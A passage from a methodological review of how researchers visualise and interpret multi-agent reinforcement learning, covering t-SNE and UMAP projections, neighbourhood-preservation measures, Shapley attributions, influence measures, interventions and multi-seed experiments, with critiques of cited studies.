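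To learn why misuse persists, Jeon and colleagues interviewed 12 people who use projections in their work. Eight had adjusted the settings by hand to get a plot that was attractive or easy to interpret, with well-separated groups. Four said they did so without understanding what the settings did. Three used UMAP because they feared that reviewers would criticise anything else. Others followed advice from colleagues, earlier papers or ChatGPT.

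The researchers also interviewed eight experts on projection methods. Five blamed the excellent t-SNE and UMAP software, which makes alternatives seem inconvenient. Two suggested that people prefer plots with clear clusters. However, *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) finds that researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business use PCA much more often than t-SNE or UMAP.

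In the 2025 version of their paper, Jeon and colleagues somewhat reluctantly proposed that software should choose the projection. An analyst would give the data and the task to a hypothetical program called VoyagerDR, which would select the method and its settings. They recognised that people might then never learn to judge a projection for themselves. The more cautious 2026 version recommends automating the repetitive work and warning users about poor settings, but letting them make the final choice.

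The disagreement is partly about whether one projection can be best. For a narrow task, such as finding the agents most similar to a given one, software can score many plots and choose the best. In open-ended exploration, an analyst may learn more from seeing where two plots differ, and a program that shows only the best-scoring plot would hide those differences.

### Reading exploration from the size of a plot

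In *Constructive Conflict-Driven Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Diversity*, Mai, Yin and colleagues (2025) present CoDiCon, an algorithm that adds a little competition to a cooperative team by giving its members different extra rewards based on a learned ranking. They compared it with MAPPO, a standard algorithm for cooperative teams, and with a version of CoDiCon without the ranking. For each algorithm, they recorded 50 episodes of StarCraft battles after training, combined the states and rewards into vectors, and plotted the vectors with t-SNE.

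Mai and colleagues cited the "larger canvas size" of MAPPO's t-SNE plot as evidence that MAPPO explored more meaningless states. But if they ran t-SNE separately for each algorithm, the plot sizes aren't comparable, because t-SNE doesn't preserve the overall scale of the data.

A single t-SNE run on all the teams' data would be better, because the points would at least share one set of axes. Even then, the adjustable widths would enlarge densely visited regions and shrink sparse ones. Mai and colleagues don't report the perplexity or whether they used one run or several. The number of points could also have differed, since 50 long battles produce more states than 50 short ones, and a t-SNE plot with more points usually covers a larger area.

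The records come from trained policies, so they can show only which states the agents visited after learning, not how they explored while learning. Mai and colleagues coloured the points by reward and interpreted the warm colours as high-value actions at key points. Because reward was one of the inputs to t-SNE, points with similar rewards may lie together for that reason alone. A histogram of the rewards would show which algorithm earned high rewards more often.

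Mai and colleagues measured CoDiCon's scores separately, so none of this undermines its better results in most of the test games. Their paper also includes heatmaps, which are a more reliable picture of where agents went because they count visits to actual places, so distance and area keep their ordinary meaning. In a game with four rooms around a central one, the bottom room held the most food, and no agent could collect all of it alone in the 17 steps allowed. The heatmaps show that two CoDiCon agents went to the bottom room, while agents trained with a rival method spread out across all four.

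Other papers have made similar comparisons, some more carefully than others. Captions in *Policy Representation via Diffusion Probability Model for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) interpret the distance between points on a t-SNE plot as the difference between states, which is unreliable for large distances. *Deep Intrinsically Motivated Exploration in Continuous Control* (2022) embeds the states from two methods together and reports the perplexity, but uses only one training seed. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) avoids the problem by measuring how much of the environment the agents covered over ten independent runs. Researchers could measure coverage in StarCraft by dividing the battlefield into cells and counting how many each team enters in the same number of steps.

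### Using a plot to find candidates

Projections are still worth using. Linderman and Steinerberger prove in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* (2017) that t-SNE can recover well-separated clusters. Their analysis shows that points from the same cluster move together, but *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (2018) points out that this alone doesn't stop whole clusters from overlapping. According to Bergam and colleagues, the 2018 paper also proves that sufficiently well-separated clusters stay separate on the plot.

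A two-dimensional plot is a reasonable way to choose which agents to examine. An analyst who selects a false cluster may discover the mistake in the replays and action counts, and will have lost only a little time. Missing a real cluster is worse, because nothing prompts the analyst to look again. To reduce this risk, the software could also list the agents furthest from their nearest neighbours in the original feature vectors.

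Two common measures test whether a plot preserves neighbourhoods. Trustworthiness penalises false neighbours, which are close on the plot but not in the data:

T(k) = 1 − [2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1))] Σᵢ Σⱼ (r(i, j) − k)

Here n is the number of agents and k is the number of neighbours to check, which must be less than half of n. For each agent i, the inner sum covers every agent j that is among i's k nearest neighbours on the plot but not in the data. The rank r(i, j) is j's place when the software sorts all the other agents by their distance from i in the data. Continuity penalises missing neighbours, which are close in the data but not on the plot:

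C(k) = 1 − [2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1))] Σᵢ Σⱼ (r′(i, j) − k)

This time the inner sum covers i's k nearest neighbours in the data that are not among its k nearest on the plot, and r′(i, j) is j's rank on the plot. Both measures equal 1 when every point has the same k nearest neighbours on the plot as in the data.

Trustworthiness is averaged over all points, so it can be high even when a few points are badly misplaced. Suppose a plot of 216 snakes misplaces five that have learned to trap opponents. Each trapper's ten nearest neighbours on the plot are all false, ranking 110th on average by distance in the original data, while the other snakes' neighbourhoods are correct. The total penalty is 5 × 10 × (110 − 10) = 5,000, which still gives a trustworthiness of 0.99. Jeon and colleagues recommend marking the poorly placed points on the plot, which would make the five trappers stand out.

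Neither trustworthiness nor continuity can detect exaggerated gaps. Adding a constant to every squared distance doesn't change which agents are closest, so the resulting impostor dataset gets the same scores as the original.

Analysts should also repeat the projection from several starting positions and at several perplexities, choosing the settings in advance or by a quality measure instead of by appearance. A cluster that appears in only one plot is probably produced by the projection, but even a cluster that appears in all of them may be exaggerated, because the theorem about impostors holds at every perplexity. Since every repetition uses the same trained agents, this check doesn't test whether new training seeds would produce the same behaviour.

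The most direct way to check whether groups are separate is to cluster the original feature vectors before drawing anything, then colour the points by cluster. The analyst can also calculate the silhouette score from these vectors. If agents are on average 4.0 from the other members of their own cluster and 4.3 from the members of the nearest other cluster, the score is about 0.07, however wide the gap looks on the screen. If the second distance is 12, the score is 0.67. Since methods such as K-means divide any data into clusters, the analyst should compare the score with that of artificial vectors that have the same averages and correlations but no clusters.

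## How one agent's behaviour depends on another's

A cluster of similar teams doesn't show whether the members of each team respond to one another. Two robots that always go to different apples may be responding to each other, or each may have learned a fixed habit in training that happens to suit its partner. Correlated actions are the weakest evidence of a response, because a shared environment can also produce them. Attribution scores and similar activity inside two agents' networks give more detail but are easy to misread. The strongest evidence comes from changing one agent's action and measuring what another agent does.

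### Acting in step

On a timeline, two agents can appear to coordinate when they are only responding to the same changes in their environment. Suppose two traffic lights respond only to the queues at their own junctions. Each gives west–east traffic a green light 90 per cent of the time during a period of west–east traffic, and 10 per cent of the time during an equally long period of north–south traffic. The correlation between the lights is zero within each period but 0.64 over both, entirely because the traffic changes direction. Heatmaps can mislead in the same way, because two snakes may spend their time in the same corner only because fruit keeps appearing there.

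An analyst can estimate the effect of the schedule by pairing one light's record from one episode with the other light's record from a different episode with the same schedule. Lights in different episodes can't respond to each other, so any correlation in these mixed pairs must come from the schedule or from fixed patterns in how the lights switch. A higher correlation in pairs from the same episode would mean that something within the episode links the lights, but this could still be a chance event that affects both, such as a burst of cars passing through one junction and then the other.

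### Shapley values

Attribution methods score how much each input contributed to a network's output. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of games where players share a joint payoff, is the average change in the output when an input becomes known, over all the orders in which the inputs could become known:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of inputs, the sum covers every set S of inputs that doesn't include i, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are known. In an invented example, a traffic light's network has two inputs, its own queue and its neighbour's light:

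| Known inputs | Probability of a west–east green light |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 |
| Own queue | 0.70 |
| Neighbour's light | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.90 |

The queue adds 0.20 if it becomes known first and 0.30 if it becomes known second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.25. The neighbour's light adds 0.10 if known first and 0.20 if known second, so its value is 0.15. The two values add up to 0.40, the difference between knowing neither input and knowing both.

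A network can't run with an input missing, so the software fills the gap with values from other recorded steps. This can create combinations that never occur in traffic, such as an empty road beside a neighbour that has been sending cars down it for minutes, and the network's output for them may be meaningless. The number of sets also grows quickly, passing a million at twenty inputs, so software usually estimates the values from a sample of them.

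*Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2025) describes another use of Shapley values, dividing a team's success among its members. Here v(S) is the team's return when only the agents in S take part, and researchers have to decide what the absent agents do instead. If absent agents stand still, a robot whose job is to block a corridor by standing still may get no credit.

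### Trees that imitate a network

A decision tree reaches a prediction through a series of simple questions, such as whether more than five cars are waiting. The trees in MARLens and the air traffic system approximate a network, so a tree explains the network's decision only if it predicts the same one.

Researchers call the rate at which a decision tree agrees with the network "fidelity", and they need to report it for the decisions that matter as well as overall. A traffic light in MARLens makes 160 decisions in an episode. If it switched direction in 16 of them, a tree with the single rule "never switch" would agree with the network 90 per cent of the time but miss every switch.

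Even perfect agreement between the tree and the network doesn't prove that they use the same inputs. If the queues at two neighbouring junctions always grow together, a tree that uses the neighbour's queue can match a network that uses only its own junction's queue. Only cases where the queues differ can show which queue the network uses.

### Reading cooperation into a chord diagram

MARLens uses both methods. It draws the four traffic lights as coloured arcs of a ring, with bars around the outside for the Shapley values of each light's inputs. Each bar has the colour of the light its input describes. Chords across the ring show which lights affect one another's decisions. A chord's width represents the number of inputs involved, so a wide chord could stand for many weak influences.

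In the second case study, a professor examined the test episode and noticed that the tallest bars beside a light tended to be in the colours of other lights. She concluded that the agents observe each other's actions, "reflecting the process of cooperation among agents".

The design of the networks suggests a simpler explanation. Each light's actor chooses actions from local observations, but the critic that scores those actions in training receives data from all four lights. Zhang and colleagues don't specify which network the bars describe. If they describe the critic, about three-quarters of the inputs come from other lights, so the tallest bar would have another light's colour about 75 per cent of the time even if an input's importance had nothing to do with where it came from.

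A good critic should also give weight to neighbouring junctions, because the light at junction A1 determines how many cars reach A0. It would do so even if it ran on a mechanical timer, so a large attribution in the critic may reflect shared traffic rather than cooperation between the agents.

If the bars describe the actor instead, an input that seems to belong to a neighbour may be local. The professor found that the road from A1 to A0 was important to A0's decisions. Cars on that road wait at A0, so a light that served only its own queues would depend on that road too.

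She then looked at time step 1,000, when similar numbers of cars were waiting in both directions at A0. The widest chord ran from A1 to A0, and the tree for A0's critic relied mainly on information about A1, including the probability that A1 would give west–east traffic a green light. She concluded that A0 chose west–east because north–south might have disrupted A1. But the critic takes no part in choosing actions after training, and A0's actor made this choice without information about A1's light.

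During training, the critic scored A0's actions according to what A1 was doing, which may have taught A0 a habit that usually suits A1. This would be a kind of coordination, but A0 would not be responding to A1 at step 1,000.

Researchers could replace A1's policy with one from another training run that had performed equally well with its own partners. If queues became longer, the original lights had probably adapted to each other. Shapley values for A0's actor alone would show which local observations it uses.

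### Similar activity inside two networks

MIXTAPE groups agents by their activations, the numbers that units inside a neural network produce as it processes an observation. Kitware built on a 2025 study by Pinto and colleagues of joint brain states in coordinating pairs, and extended the method to any number of players. Kitware says the result shows when agents synchronise their decisions, but doesn't give a formula for the similarity.

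Poupart and colleagues list parameter sharing, where agents use all or part of the same network, among the most common methods for training teams. Two agents with identical networks and no memory produce identical activations whenever they receive the same observation, even in separate games. But a robot that guards the base and a partner that collects apples may depend on each other completely while their activations differ.

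When two agents' networks are trained separately, a unit in one has no natural counterpart in the other, so an analyst can't compare them unit by unit. The analyst can instead check whether the two networks' activity changes at the same moments, although a shared event such as an explosion would also change both.

Research on brains gives some reason to look for synchrony anyway. *Neural Synchrony Between Socially* (2026) cites evidence that synchrony between people's brains predicts coordination and is more than a by-product of seeing and hearing the same things. It extends the idea to the internal representations of two language-model agents in conversation. UCLA Health's *Study finds parallels between biological and artificial intelligence social behavior* describes a 2025 *Nature* study that found similar neural mechanisms of social interaction in brains and AI systems. For a trained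 team, pairing agents' activations from different episodes would again show how much similarity arises without interaction.

### Messages that the listener ignores

Sometimes one agent's behaviour seems to carry information for another agent that doesn't use it. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of agents on a simple game with new random payoffs in every round. Both agents saw the payoffs and exchanged messages, then acted at the same time. One agent learned to send messages that clearly signalled its next action.

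The researchers measured this link by the mutual information between an agent's message and its own action. They then trained new pairs but replaced every message with a random one before the partner received it, so that communication was impossible. They also trained agents that used separate networks for messages and actions. These are the results for the smallest game, with two actions per agent:

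| Training | Link between message and own action |
|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 ± 0.040 |
| Messages scrambled before delivery | 0.198 ± 0.038 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 ± 0.002 |

The link between an agent's messages and its actions was just as strong when no other agent could receive the messages. It arose because the same inner layers produced both. These layers had learned to separate situations by the best action, so the messages followed the same pattern.

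Lowe and colleagues changed the messages that trained agents received and measured the effect on their action probabilities. In 89.3 per cent of the smallest games, the effect was within 2 per cent of its lowest possible value. With eight actions per agent, the share rose to 99.9 per cent. Each agent could already infer about as much about its partner's likely action from the payoff table as from the message.

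An analyst looking at a timeline of messages and actions would probably have concluded that the agents were announcing their plans. Switching off the messages could also have misled the analyst. Lowe and colleagues warn that a network may fail when its message inputs are all zero, even if the messages contained nothing useful, because it never received such inputs in training. Replacing each message with another that the partner could have sent avoids this problem.

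### Changing one agent's action

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for the influence of one agent's action on the others. At a given time step, the influence of agent k is:

cₖ = Σⱼ KL( p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ, uⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ, uⱼ) )

The sum covers every other agent j. The first distribution contains j's action probabilities given the action aₖ that k took, j's own observation sⱼ and the memory uⱼ held in j's network. The second is the average of j's action probabilities over all the actions ã that k could have taken, weighted by how likely k was to take each one:

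p(aⱼ | sⱼ, uⱼ) = Σ p(aⱼ | ã, sⱼ, uⱼ) p(ã | sⱼ, uⱼ)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two is zero if j would have behaved the same way whatever k did.

Suppose robot A goes left or right with equal probability. Robot B goes left with probability 0.9 if A goes right, and 0.3 if A goes left, so B's average probability of going left is 0.6. If A goes right, its influence on B is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or 0.23. If A goes left, its influence is 0.18. The average of the two, about 0.2, is the mutual information between the robots' actions in this situation.

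The calculation keeps B's observation and memory the same in both cases, so only A's action can explain the difference. It also requires A to act first and B to know what A did. If the robots could influence each other within one step, the calculation would be circular. To avoid this, Jaques and colleagues' basic version divides the agents into influencers, which act first, and agents that they can influence. Their later versions measure the effect on the next time step, so every agent can influence every other.

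The measure also depends on how predictable A is. If A goes right 99 per cent of the time, B's average probability of going left becomes 0.894, and A's influence when it goes right falls to about 0.0002. B would still react just as strongly if A went left. To find out whether B can respond to A, an analyst should therefore weight A's possible actions equally.

Jaques and colleagues gave agents an extra reward for influencing each other's actions, to encourage coordination in games about gathering apples. In one game, an agent trained this way moved only when it was going after an apple. When it set off towards an apple that a second agent couldn't see, its movement changed the second agent's action probabilities. A heatmap of the first agent's positions would not have shown that its movements had become a signal to the second agent.

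In an experiment with messages, an agent's influence was above its own average in fewer than 10 per cent of time steps. Averaging influence over an episode would hide these moments, so a visualisation tool would do better to plot influence over time and let the analyst open the replay at each peak.

Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that one agent can influence another without cooperating with it. For example, a robot that blocks a doorway strongly influences a robot trying to get through. The researchers argue that influence through messages is different, because the listener can ignore messages that don't help it. Across 100 combinations of training settings and seeds, agents that were more influenced by messages tended to get higher rewards, with a correlation of 0.67 in one game and 0.34 in the other. This fits their argument, but successful training could also have produced both better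 listeners and higher rewards.

For the traffic lights in MARLens, the formula would give an influence of zero within a time step, because A0's actor doesn't receive A1's action. A1 can still affect A0 later through the cars it releases. To measure this delayed effect, researchers could save the simulator's state, change A1's light for ten seconds, run the original and altered versions forward with the same seed, and compare A0's choices over the next few minutes. Lowe and colleagues suggest a similar extension for messages, which would measure changes in behaviour over a limited period and sample the possible messages to save computing time.

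### Testing explanations by altering the game

Researchers have used interventions to test attribution. A saliency map is an attribution drawn over an image. In one version, software blurs each part of a game's screen in turn and colours the parts where blurring changes the network's output most. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims about game-playing agents, all based on saliency maps. Forty offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with more direct experimental evidence.

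They tested three explanations of their own with Toybox, a version of Atari games that lets researchers change the game's state. In Breakout, the saliency map was bright around a tunnel through the bricks, which suggested the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright area should have moved with the tunnel when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, but it weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. Mirroring the whole scene, including the ball and the paddle, didn't preserve the pattern either.

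This shows that the brightness depended on where the tunnel was. It doesn't fully rule out aiming, because the researchers measured only the saliency, not where the agent sent the ball. An agent might have learned to aim at tunnels only in some places.

In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the agent's own character. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways, such as fixing it or replacing it with random numbers. The agent received less reward under all four, often because it died early, so the score affected its behaviour. But the score's saliency changed over time in almost the same way in each case, whether the reward fell slightly or a lot. The saliency map correctly suggested that the score mattered, but didn't show how the agent used it.

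The third test comes closest to testing interaction. The maps gave Atrey and colleagues the impression that enemies were more salient when near the agent. When they moved the enemies closer or further away, the correlation between distance and saliency was no stronger than 0.063 for any of the five enemies. From the maps alone, someone might have reported that the agent tracks nearby enemies.

Changing a game can introduce new errors. Atrey and colleagues call an intervention "fat-hand" if it accidentally changes something else that matters. For example, if an analyst moves robot B to see how A responds, B may no longer be the robot nearest to the apple, and A may react to that instead of to B's position. The analyst could also move the apple to keep the distances the same, and compare the results.

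### Changing activations and running explanations as strategies

More recent work by Poupart and colleagues also recommends intervening inside the network. They propose applying several methods from research on image and language models to teams of agents, including activation patching. For example, a researcher could record A's activations when B goes left, then insert some of them while A is responding to B going right. If A now acts as though B had gone left, those activations carry information about B that A uses. This is a stronger test than checking whether the two agents' activations are similar.

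Poupart and colleagues also suggest sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large set, in the hope that people can interpret each feature. Circuit discovery looks for the small part of a network that produces a particular behaviour. Steering changes activations to alter what an agent does, and they cite earlier work that used it to make an agent favour different goals. Their paper contains no experiments on teams. They also warn that such methods can create illusions of understanding and that causal effects are hard to separate.

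*MEASE* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested an explanation of a whole team's behaviour by having the team follow it. The method turns recorded episodes into a short timed script of joint actions. It divides each episode into intervals, keeps the actions that at least two agents take, and merges repeated steps. In the script for a StarCraft battle with four tanks, the tanks back away, spread out north and south, advance, and then attack the enemies one at a time.

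Wai and colleagues ran the script for ten sets of 1,000 episodes and compared it with the trained policy and with three altered scripts:

| Strategy | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Trained policy | 93.7% |
| Extracted script | 93.2% |
| Script with "south, north" changed to "west, north" at step 4 | 88.1% |
| Script with altered movement at step 8 | 69.9% |
| Script without spreading out | 19.8% |

The altered scripts are good evidence that spreading out helps the tanks to win. Wai and colleagues also conclude that the script captures how the tanks coordinate. But a fixed script uses no observations, so a tank following it can't respond to its teammates. Its success suggests that the tanks hardly need to respond to one another to win this battle, because good timing is enough. The battle also has little randomness, which makes a fixed script more likely to work. Wai and colleagues also extracted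 scripts for two games with random object positions, but they report win rates only for the StarCraft battle.

The trained tanks may respond to each other in ways that seldom affect the result, so equal win rates don't show that they ignore each other. To test for such responses, researchers could have three tanks follow the script while the fourth uses its trained policy, then alter one scripted tank's movement and measure how the fourth tank's action probabilities change.

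## Retraining agents under changed settings and rewards

Changing one robot's action shows how its partner responds, but not which part of the partner's training produced that response. To find out whether an environment setting caused a behaviour, researchers have to change the setting and train new agents.

### Separating the setting from the seed

One training run per setting isn't enough to show how agents behave in different settings. *Emergent Collaborative and Competitive Behavior*, a page in the manual of the simulation package Abmarl, covers agents called foragers, which collect resources on a grid and can see only three squares away. The developers trained one forager alone, then several together, then several with hunters that could kill them. The lone forager searched by moving clockwise around the edge of the map. Foragers in a group also moved clockwise but kept out of one another's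 sight. When hunters chased them, they ran in different directions.

Foragers can hardly learn to escape from hunters they never meet, so the splitting probably depends on the setting. But nothing in the rewards favours clockwise over anticlockwise, so foragers trained with another seed might go the other way. The developers describe what they saw in videos and don't report any repeated runs.

Suppose a researcher suspects that a penalty for each step makes snakes turn less often. They could test all 18 combinations of two game modes, three map sizes and three step rewards (a penalty, nothing or a bonus). With four seeds for each combination and three snakes per scenario, they would train 72 scenarios and 216 agents, the same totals as in MARLViz. They could instead start from one standard setting and change one factor at a time. This needs only six combinations, so 72 training runs would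 allow 12 seeds for each. But this design would miss an effect that the penalty has only on small maps, unless the standard map was small.

Three seeds per setting are very few. There are 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three, so even if the penalty had no effect, all three runs with it would have fewer turns than all three without it 1 time in 20. With five seeds per setting, the figure is 1 in 252.

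The researcher should also choose the measure, such as turns per 100 steps, before looking at the results, and report how much it varies between seeds. The standard error of the difference between two settings is

SE = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations across seeds, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of seeds. Suppose snakes average 12 turns per 100 steps with the penalty and 18 without it, with a standard deviation of 4 in both settings. With four seeds each, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 13, so the penalty may have no effect. With 12 seeds each, it runs from 2.6 to 9.4.

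### Scarce apples and long time-outs

An early experiment of this kind tested whether scarcity makes agents aggressive. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained pairs of agents on a game called Gathering. An agent earns 1 point for each apple it collects, and a new apple appears in the same place after a fixed time. Agents can also fire a beam, and an agent hit twice leaves the game for a while. Hits don't directly change either agent's score.

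The researchers varied how long apples took to return and how long an agent stayed out of the game after being hit. They measured aggression as the number of beams fired per unit of time that both agents were in the game. After 40 million training steps, agents fired more often where apples were scarce or the time-out was long. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When apples were very plentiful, agents had little reason to attack, because one agent couldn't collect them all.

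Longer time-outs led to more conflict, even though Leibo and colleagues describe them as a higher cost of conflict. Only the agent that gets hit has to sit out, while the other benefits because it has the apples to itself for longer.

Beam use is easy to count, but it may not always reflect aggression. Firing carries no direct penalty, and an agent waiting for apples to return has little else to do. Counting how often agents hit each other would help to separate attacks from idle firing.

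In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one of them catches it, each wolf within a certain distance earns a reward, and the reward is larger if both are that close. Increasing this distance or the group reward led to more joint captures. The wolves learned to cooperate either by meeting first and hunting together, or by having one wolf find the prey and wait for the other.

The learning algorithm mattered as well as the environment. Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues suggest that larger networks helped agents learn the harder behaviour in each game, which was aiming at a moving rival in Gathering and coordinating with a partner in Wolfpack. A claim that scarcity causes aggression therefore applies to a particular kind of learner. The researchers don't report how many seeds they used, so it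 is hard to judge how reliable the smaller differences are.

In later experiments with language-model agents, scarcity had quite different effects. *The Energy Society* (2026) cut the jobs available to its agents from 12 to 6 per round. The larger models stayed active for fewer rounds on average, as expected, but the three small models remained active throughout. Two agents became more efficient when the group was cooperating, perhaps because good jobs were easier to spot in a shorter list. The agents were not retrained for the scarce setting, so the experiment did not test what they would learn from scarcity.

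*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) tested seven small language models that repeatedly decided whether to use a resource that could serve between one and six of them. It switched learning, differences between models and group formation on and off separately. When the resource was scarce, learning and differences between models made overload more common, while group formation reduced it.

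### Hide-and-seek without walls

Omidshafiei and colleagues tested MOHBA using four labelled stages from a study that had six. In that study, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers. At each step, hiders earned 1 point if they were all out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. Seekers received the opposite. For the first 40 per cent of each episode, the seekers couldn't move and nobody earned points. Agents could move boxes and ramps or lock them in place, but earned nothing for doing so.

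At first, the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders learned to build forts from boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and 10 million episodes later the hiders learned to lock the ramps far away. The researchers expected this to be the last stage. But by 380 million episodes, the seekers had learned to climb a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" the box to the fort, which the game's physics unintentionally allowed. The hiders then learned to lock all the boxes before building.

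The researchers could not have planned to measure box surfing, because they didn't know it was possible. Discoveries like this require open-ended observation, which is where visualisation tools are most useful.

Baker and colleagues then reduced the variety of the training environments. Four of their results form a small grid of two factors:

| | Random walls | No walls |
|---|---|---|
| Teams of one to three | 6 stages | 4 stages |
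| One agent per team | 6 stages | 2 stages |

Limiting each team to one agent removed two stages when the environment had no walls but made no difference when it had them. Varying team size only in the standard environment, which has walls, would have missed this effect. The results include one number per setting and no measure of the spread between seeds, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

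A stage may also be missing because training was too short or too small in scale. In the standard environment, runs that used much less data per update never reached the fourth stage.

Changes to the rewards had effects that the researchers didn't always anticipate. In one version, hiders could also earn points by eating food while they were hidden, and each piece of food reappeared elsewhere in a central square after they ate it. The researchers varied only the size of this square:

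| Side of the food area, as a share of the playing area | What the hiders learned | Training needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | A fort around the whole food area | 15 billion samples |
| 1/5 | A fort around the whole food area | 45 billion samples |
| 1/4 | A small fort, ignoring the food | – |

In another version, seekers earned points only for collecting food, and hiders lost points when seekers collected it. The researchers hoped the hiders would build large forts around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner before the chase began and walled them in with boxes. This strategy would look like a failure on a chart that measured only how much food the forts enclosed.

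*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg et al., 2025) studied much larger environments, with maps from 64 × 64 to 1,024 × 1,024 cells and populations that exceeded 60,000 agents. These agents evolve through mutation and survival instead of training on rewards. Long trips inland to gather resources emerged less reliably on small maps. The starting population grew in proportion to the map's area, so agents were equally crowded at the start, but this comparison can't separate the effect of more space from that of more agents.

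### Learning rates, shared rewards and longer training

*Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (Zhang and Zhao, 2026) reports one of the most thorough recent experiments. In its simulation, 448 cooperators produce a resource that everyone consumes, and 192 defectors only consume it. Each agent learns separately when to move left or right around a ring of 64 patches. Zhang and Zhao tested every combination of 15 learning rates for the cooperators and 15 for the defectors. They used ten seeds for each combination, except at one defector rate, where they used 20, which made 2,400 training runs in total. They counted each run of 640 agents as a single observation.

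They then stopped the learning and tested the agents from new starting positions. In every combination, the agents' average total payoff was 74 to 1,417 lower than the 2,199 they would have earned by moving at random. Cooperators had learned to move towards patches with more of the resource, and the resulting crowding lowered payoffs by more than the extra resource raised them.

In some runs, the crowds travelled around the ring in bands. When defectors learned at a rate of 0.05, raising the cooperators' rate from 0.079 to 0.126 increased the number of runs with travelling bands from 0 to 19 out of 20. But when defectors learned at 0.14 or more, bands appeared in at most one run in ten, whatever the cooperators' rate. Testing only one defector rate would have given a misleading picture of the effect of the cooperators' rate.

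The direction of travel was random, since left and right were equivalent. To test whether the bands depended on the agents' shared preference for one direction, Zhang and Zhao averaged each trained policy with its mirror image. In one setting, this reduced the number of tests with travelling bands from 49 out of 50 to none. The crowds remained but were smaller.

They also retrained the agents with a changed reward, which penalised each agent for crowding the others. When both groups learned at a rate of 0.05, the total payoff rose from 1,977 to 2,203, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 170 to 285 for the increase. They calculated both totals with the original payoffs, so the increase didn't come from a change in scoring. In another setting, the penalty raised the total from 781 to only 1,617, and bands still formed in eight of the ten runs.

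The length of training can change the answer too. Zhang and Zhao continued training in some settings, using three seeds for each of these two:

| Which agents learn | Total payoff after 200 episodes | Total payoff over episodes 1,400 to 1,600 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators only | 1,759 | 1,731 |
| Both groups | 1,977 | 1,587 |

When both groups learned, agents did better after 200 episodes but worse by the end of training. Training length also mattered in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), where doubling it from 7 to 14 million frames hardly changed the new method's agents, while agents trained with a rival method kept improving. The paper averages its results over eight held-out seeds, which guards against choosing a setting that did well only by luck on the seeds used to select it.

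Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) studied group size and shared rewards in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*. In one of their games, Commons Harvest, apples grow back faster when more remain nearby, and never grow back once a patch is empty. With two to four players, all five random seeds led to good results. With five to seven, the players stripped the patches and everyone lost out. In two other games, the total reward rose as players joined. But in one of those, the researchers had also made apples grow faster in larger groups to keep the incentives similar, so the increase wasn't due to group size alone.

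The researchers then made players share their rewards. Each player kept a share s of its own reward Rᵢ and divided the rest equally among the other n − 1 players, so its new reward was

Rᵢ′ = sRᵢ + [(1 − s)/(n − 1)] Σ Rⱼ

The sum covers all the other players. If seven players each keep 29 per cent, an apple is worth 0.29 to the player who picks it and about 0.12 to each of the others. These are results from a seven-player game:

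| Share of own reward kept | Average total reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | 208 | 231 |
| 33% | 295 | 171 |
| 29% | 540 | 45 |
| 25% | 510 | 48 |
| 22% | 524 | 30 |

The averages suggest a threshold between 33 and 29 per cent. Above it, the standard deviations were very large, probably because some runs collapsed and others didn't. Willis and colleagues used Dunnett's test, which compares several groups with one reference group, and found that players who kept 33 per cent did significantly worse than those who kept 29 per cent (p = 0.01).

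However, the researchers used the same players for every share. The players started out selfish, and the researchers lowered the share in steps, training them for another 9,000 episodes at each step. The players who kept 29 per cent had therefore trained for longer than those who kept 33. To rule out an effect of the extra training, some players could continue at 33 per cent for the same number of episodes.

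A sweep is more convincing if its result holds when another factor changes. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that cooperation fell steadily as agents explored more during training, and that this held at three population sizes.

### Thirty agents or ten scenarios

The distinction between agents and training runs also affects how to read a brushed cluster. In the invented example from MARLViz, an analyst brushed 30 of 216 snakes and found that 24 had trained with a step penalty, compared with 72 of all the snakes. Suppose the 30 snakes turn out to be ten whole scenarios of three snakes each, eight of them with the penalty. If the penalty had nothing to do with the cluster, the probability of finding at least k units with the penalty would be

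P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(K, x) C(N − K, n − x) / C(N, n)

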